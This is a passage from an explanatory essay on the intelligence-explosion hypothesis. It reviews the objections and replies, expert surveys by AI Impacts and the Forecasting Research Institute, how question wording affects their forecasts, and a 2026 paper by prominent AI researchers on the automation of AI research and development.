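- **Physical resources are limited.** Chips need energy and materials, and transistors can't shrink forever.
- **Computing power buys less and less.** Exponential growth in computing has brought only roughly linear gains on measures such as chess ratings.

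The last premise is the weakest, because progress that looks linear in chess ratings looks exponential in the odds of winning.

In answer to the first premise, researchers at Forethought and elsewhere accept that ideas get harder to find, but argue that an explosion depends on whether they get harder faster than the supply of AI researchers grows. In Jones's idea production function, the condition for an explosion is that φ + λ exceeds 1. Thorstad's evidence shows that φ was below 1 for chips, but not that φ + λ is below 1 for AI software. Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software fall on both sides of that threshold, with wide margins of error.

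His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because a shortage of chips for experiments could raise that threshold. Neither side has measured how well clever planning can replace experiments in AI research, so the philosophers' argument over the third premise is now largely about economic quantities.

### How the big surveys worked

Surveys can show how many researchers lean towards Thorstad's view or Chalmers's. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes an early survey that 170 people answered in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent thought there was an even chance that by 2040 machines could do most human professions as well as a typical person.

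That date partly reflected who answered. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, noted that 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose participants had chosen to work on building it. Only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI. Walsh asked a broader range of specialists a similar question. The median answer was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, more than twenty years later than the earlier group's.

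AI Impacts has since run four larger surveys of people who had recently published at leading AI conferences and, from 2023, in one journal. The surveys' main milestone is "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much harder test than doing the work of most professions as well as a typical person. The table gives the date by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance of HLMI.

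| Answers collected | Researchers contacted | Responses | Response rate | HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), and the 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). A Hungarian article in Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports on the fourth survey. AI Impacts published that survey in September 2026, after removing people invited by mistake and analysing the responses of the remaining 1,580.

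The forecast barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The most recently published answers show what researchers thought at the end of 2024, before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

### A tenfold speed-up and an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts asks about the consequences of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in separate questions and gives each respondent only one. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) includes the wording of the questions.

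The first question is about technology in general. Respondents assume that HLMI exists and estimate the chance of a dramatic rise, such as a tenfold one, in "the rate of global technological improvement". The rise has to come "as a result of machine intelligence", within two years in one part of the question and thirty in the other. The wording does not require AI to improve AI, so a rise caused by a huge number of machine researchers working on medicine and materials would count.

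For the second question, respondents read an argument and judge how likely it is to be "broadly correct". The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, "including further progress in AI". This loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

In a third question, respondents estimated the chance of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" within the same two periods. The table gives the median answers.

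| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold speed-up within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Tenfold speed-up within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Explosion argument broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Machines vastly better than people within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Machines vastly better than people within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Researchers' answers about the explosion argument and about a tenfold speed-up may express much the same opinion, although they gave the first about even odds and the second a 20% chance. The argument concerns a period of five years, while the 20% is for two years. If the median chance of a speed-up rises by the same amount each time the period doubles, from 20% at two years to 80% at thirty, it would be about 40% at five years, which is almost within the range that the median respondent gave the argument. The word "could"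 also makes the argument easier to accept, because someone can agree that a loop could have this effect without expecting that it will.

The median answer in 2023 was "about even", but people were almost equally divided between those who gave the argument at least about even odds of being correct and those who thought it unlikely. Of the 299 people who judged it, 29% thought it likely or quite likely to be correct, 24% chose "about even", and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. If a dozen or so people had chosen "unlikely" instead of "about even", the median would have been "unlikely". The share who gave the argument at least about even odds was 51% in 2016, 54% in 2022 and 53% in 2023, so there is no sign of a shift.

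None of these questions isolates Good's hypothesis. The explosion argument includes his feedback loop, but it ends with faster technological progress rather than machines far more intelligent than people. The third question comes closest to his conclusion, but its wording counts machines that are "vastly cheaper" as vastly better. A company that ran human-level AI for a few cents an hour could fit that description without building anything smarter than a person. The lower figures in the last two rows of the table are therefore consistent with researchers separating broad acceleration from superintelligence, but don't prove that they do.

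Between 2016 and 2023, researchers moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 14 years earlier, but their median opinion of what would follow hardly changed. Rapid progress in AI convinced many of them that HLMI was closer, but it seems to have given them little new evidence about how strong the feedback would be afterwards.

### Why small changes of wording matter so much

Some respondents forecast the "full automation of labor" instead of HLMI. This is the point when machines will be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The two forecasts are decades apart, though they should be close, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. In 2023 the dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. In the fourth survey they were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart.

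Grace and colleagues don't know why. Unlike the first version, the second starts by having people estimate when machines will replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Thinking about real jobs may remind them of obstacles they overlook when asked about "tasks". Some may also think of robots only when they read about occupations, or may estimate when employers would use the machines rather than when the machines could do the work.

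AI researchers' forecasts of when machines could replace them are especially relevant to recursive self-improvement. In 2016 the median respondent educated in Europe expected this to take 80 years, and respondents from Asia and North America expected it to take more than a century. Yet the combined forecast for machines that could do every task, including AI research, was 45 years, so at least one of these figures must be far from what the group believed.

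The form of the answer has a large effect on the forecast. Half of the respondents name the year when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will have a 50% chance of existing. The other half give the chance that it will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years, and AI Impacts works out the year from their answers. In 2023 the first method put HLMI 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. AI Impacts averages the two, so the headline date of 2047 depends partly on weighting them equally.

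Self-selection is harder to measure, because nobody knows what the people who ignored the invitation think. AI Impacts kept its invitations vague about the subject, offered a $50 reward in 2023, and compared respondents with non-respondents. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part, but seniority made little difference to opinions on how likely AI was to have extremely bad effects. This suggests that the lower response from highly cited authors did little to skew those answers, but people with strong opinions about the future of AI may still have been more likely to respond, whatever their seniority.

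Two other kinds of selection happen before anyone is invited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to work on it. The fourth survey probably also has too few people from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names. These biases may skew the results in opposite directions on some questions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

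Researchers have also been poor at predicting specific achievements. The 2023 respondents thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Three years later, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. If mathematicians confirm the claim, the combined forecast will have been much too slow in this case, but that would be little evidence of how accurate the respondents' forecasts are for robots or scientific research as a whole.

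### Later dates from a different panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a more distant date in a survey of April and May 2026. Its median expert put an 80% chance on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median date, assuming this happens, was 2050. The median for the institute's superforecasters, people with a strong record in general forecasting, was 2047.

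The institute defines AGI as AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is in one respect easier than HLMI because it leaves out physical work, yet the forecast date is eight years later. The true gap is larger, because the date assumes that AGI arrives by 2100. If the chance of that is 80%, and half of it falls before 2050, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%.

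The surveys had different respondents and different questions, so the gap doesn't mean that experts became more cautious between 2024 and 2026. The panellists were also predicting a future vote by their own panel, which is slightly different from predicting AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an earlier report that had missed a similar distinction. It had described a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match.

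Other surveys have asked how general intelligence might be reached. Brookings cites an AAAI report of March 2025 in which 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52% thought a fundamental breakthrough was still necessary. These results concern Chalmers's first premise and are not evidence against his third.

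Cybernews also asked about recursive self-improvement, which it defined as a system helping to create a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human involvement. About 26%, only 27 people, said it already existed, and another 21% expected it within two years. "Little" is open to interpretation, so a person's answer could depend on whether they think it's enough that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code or want AI to choose the research goals.

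### Laboratory staff and the paper of September 2026

Researchers at the leading AI companies seem to take an intelligence explosion more seriously than academics do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from both groups in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth. Company researchers see unreleased models and internal results that academics don't, which may explain the difference. They may also have joined these companies because they already expected AI to transform the world, and many own shares whose value depends on it. Interviews can't separate these explanations.

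Employees of AI laboratories expressed concern about the speed of progress in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter doesn't show what share of staff hold this concern, because those who disagree don't sign. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, which covered the wider field, 34% said faster global progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 34% said slower progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. The two surveys asked different questions of different samples, so it is unclear how much opinion shifted between them.

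More than twenty researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* on 28 September 2026. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Another was Eric Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who had co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel. His name on both the paper and the panel's report shows how far the subject had moved into the mainstream. The report gave the group's view, though, so we can't tell from it how much his own opinion changed.

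Hinton and his co-authors define an intelligence explosion by speed, as years of AI progress compressed into months or less, whereas Good defined it by how intelligent the machines become. AI could improve ten times faster than before for a year and then stop, which would fit the newer definition without producing anything like Good's ultraintelligent machine.

The paper describes a process of recursive self-improvement. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but full automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers because AI systems can run as many copies. The group says that "preliminary evidence" suggests this process could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. It cites Anthropic's figure of 26% of research and development work as evidence that automation is under way.

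The paper describes an intelligence explosion as possible and gives several reasons why it might not happen. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, shortages of computing hardware, the difficulty of fully automating the work and diminishing returns to research could each slow or prevent the explosion. Thorstad had made very similar objections and concluded from them that the hypothesis lacked support, while Hinton and his co-authors think the remaining chance is large enough for governments to act before the matter is settled. Someone could accept both positions, because preparing for a disaster doesn't require it to be likely.

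According to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), the group also calls the consequences of an intelligence explosion for the rest of technology "uncertain", partly because turning a breakthrough into products can require new supply chains, which take time to build.
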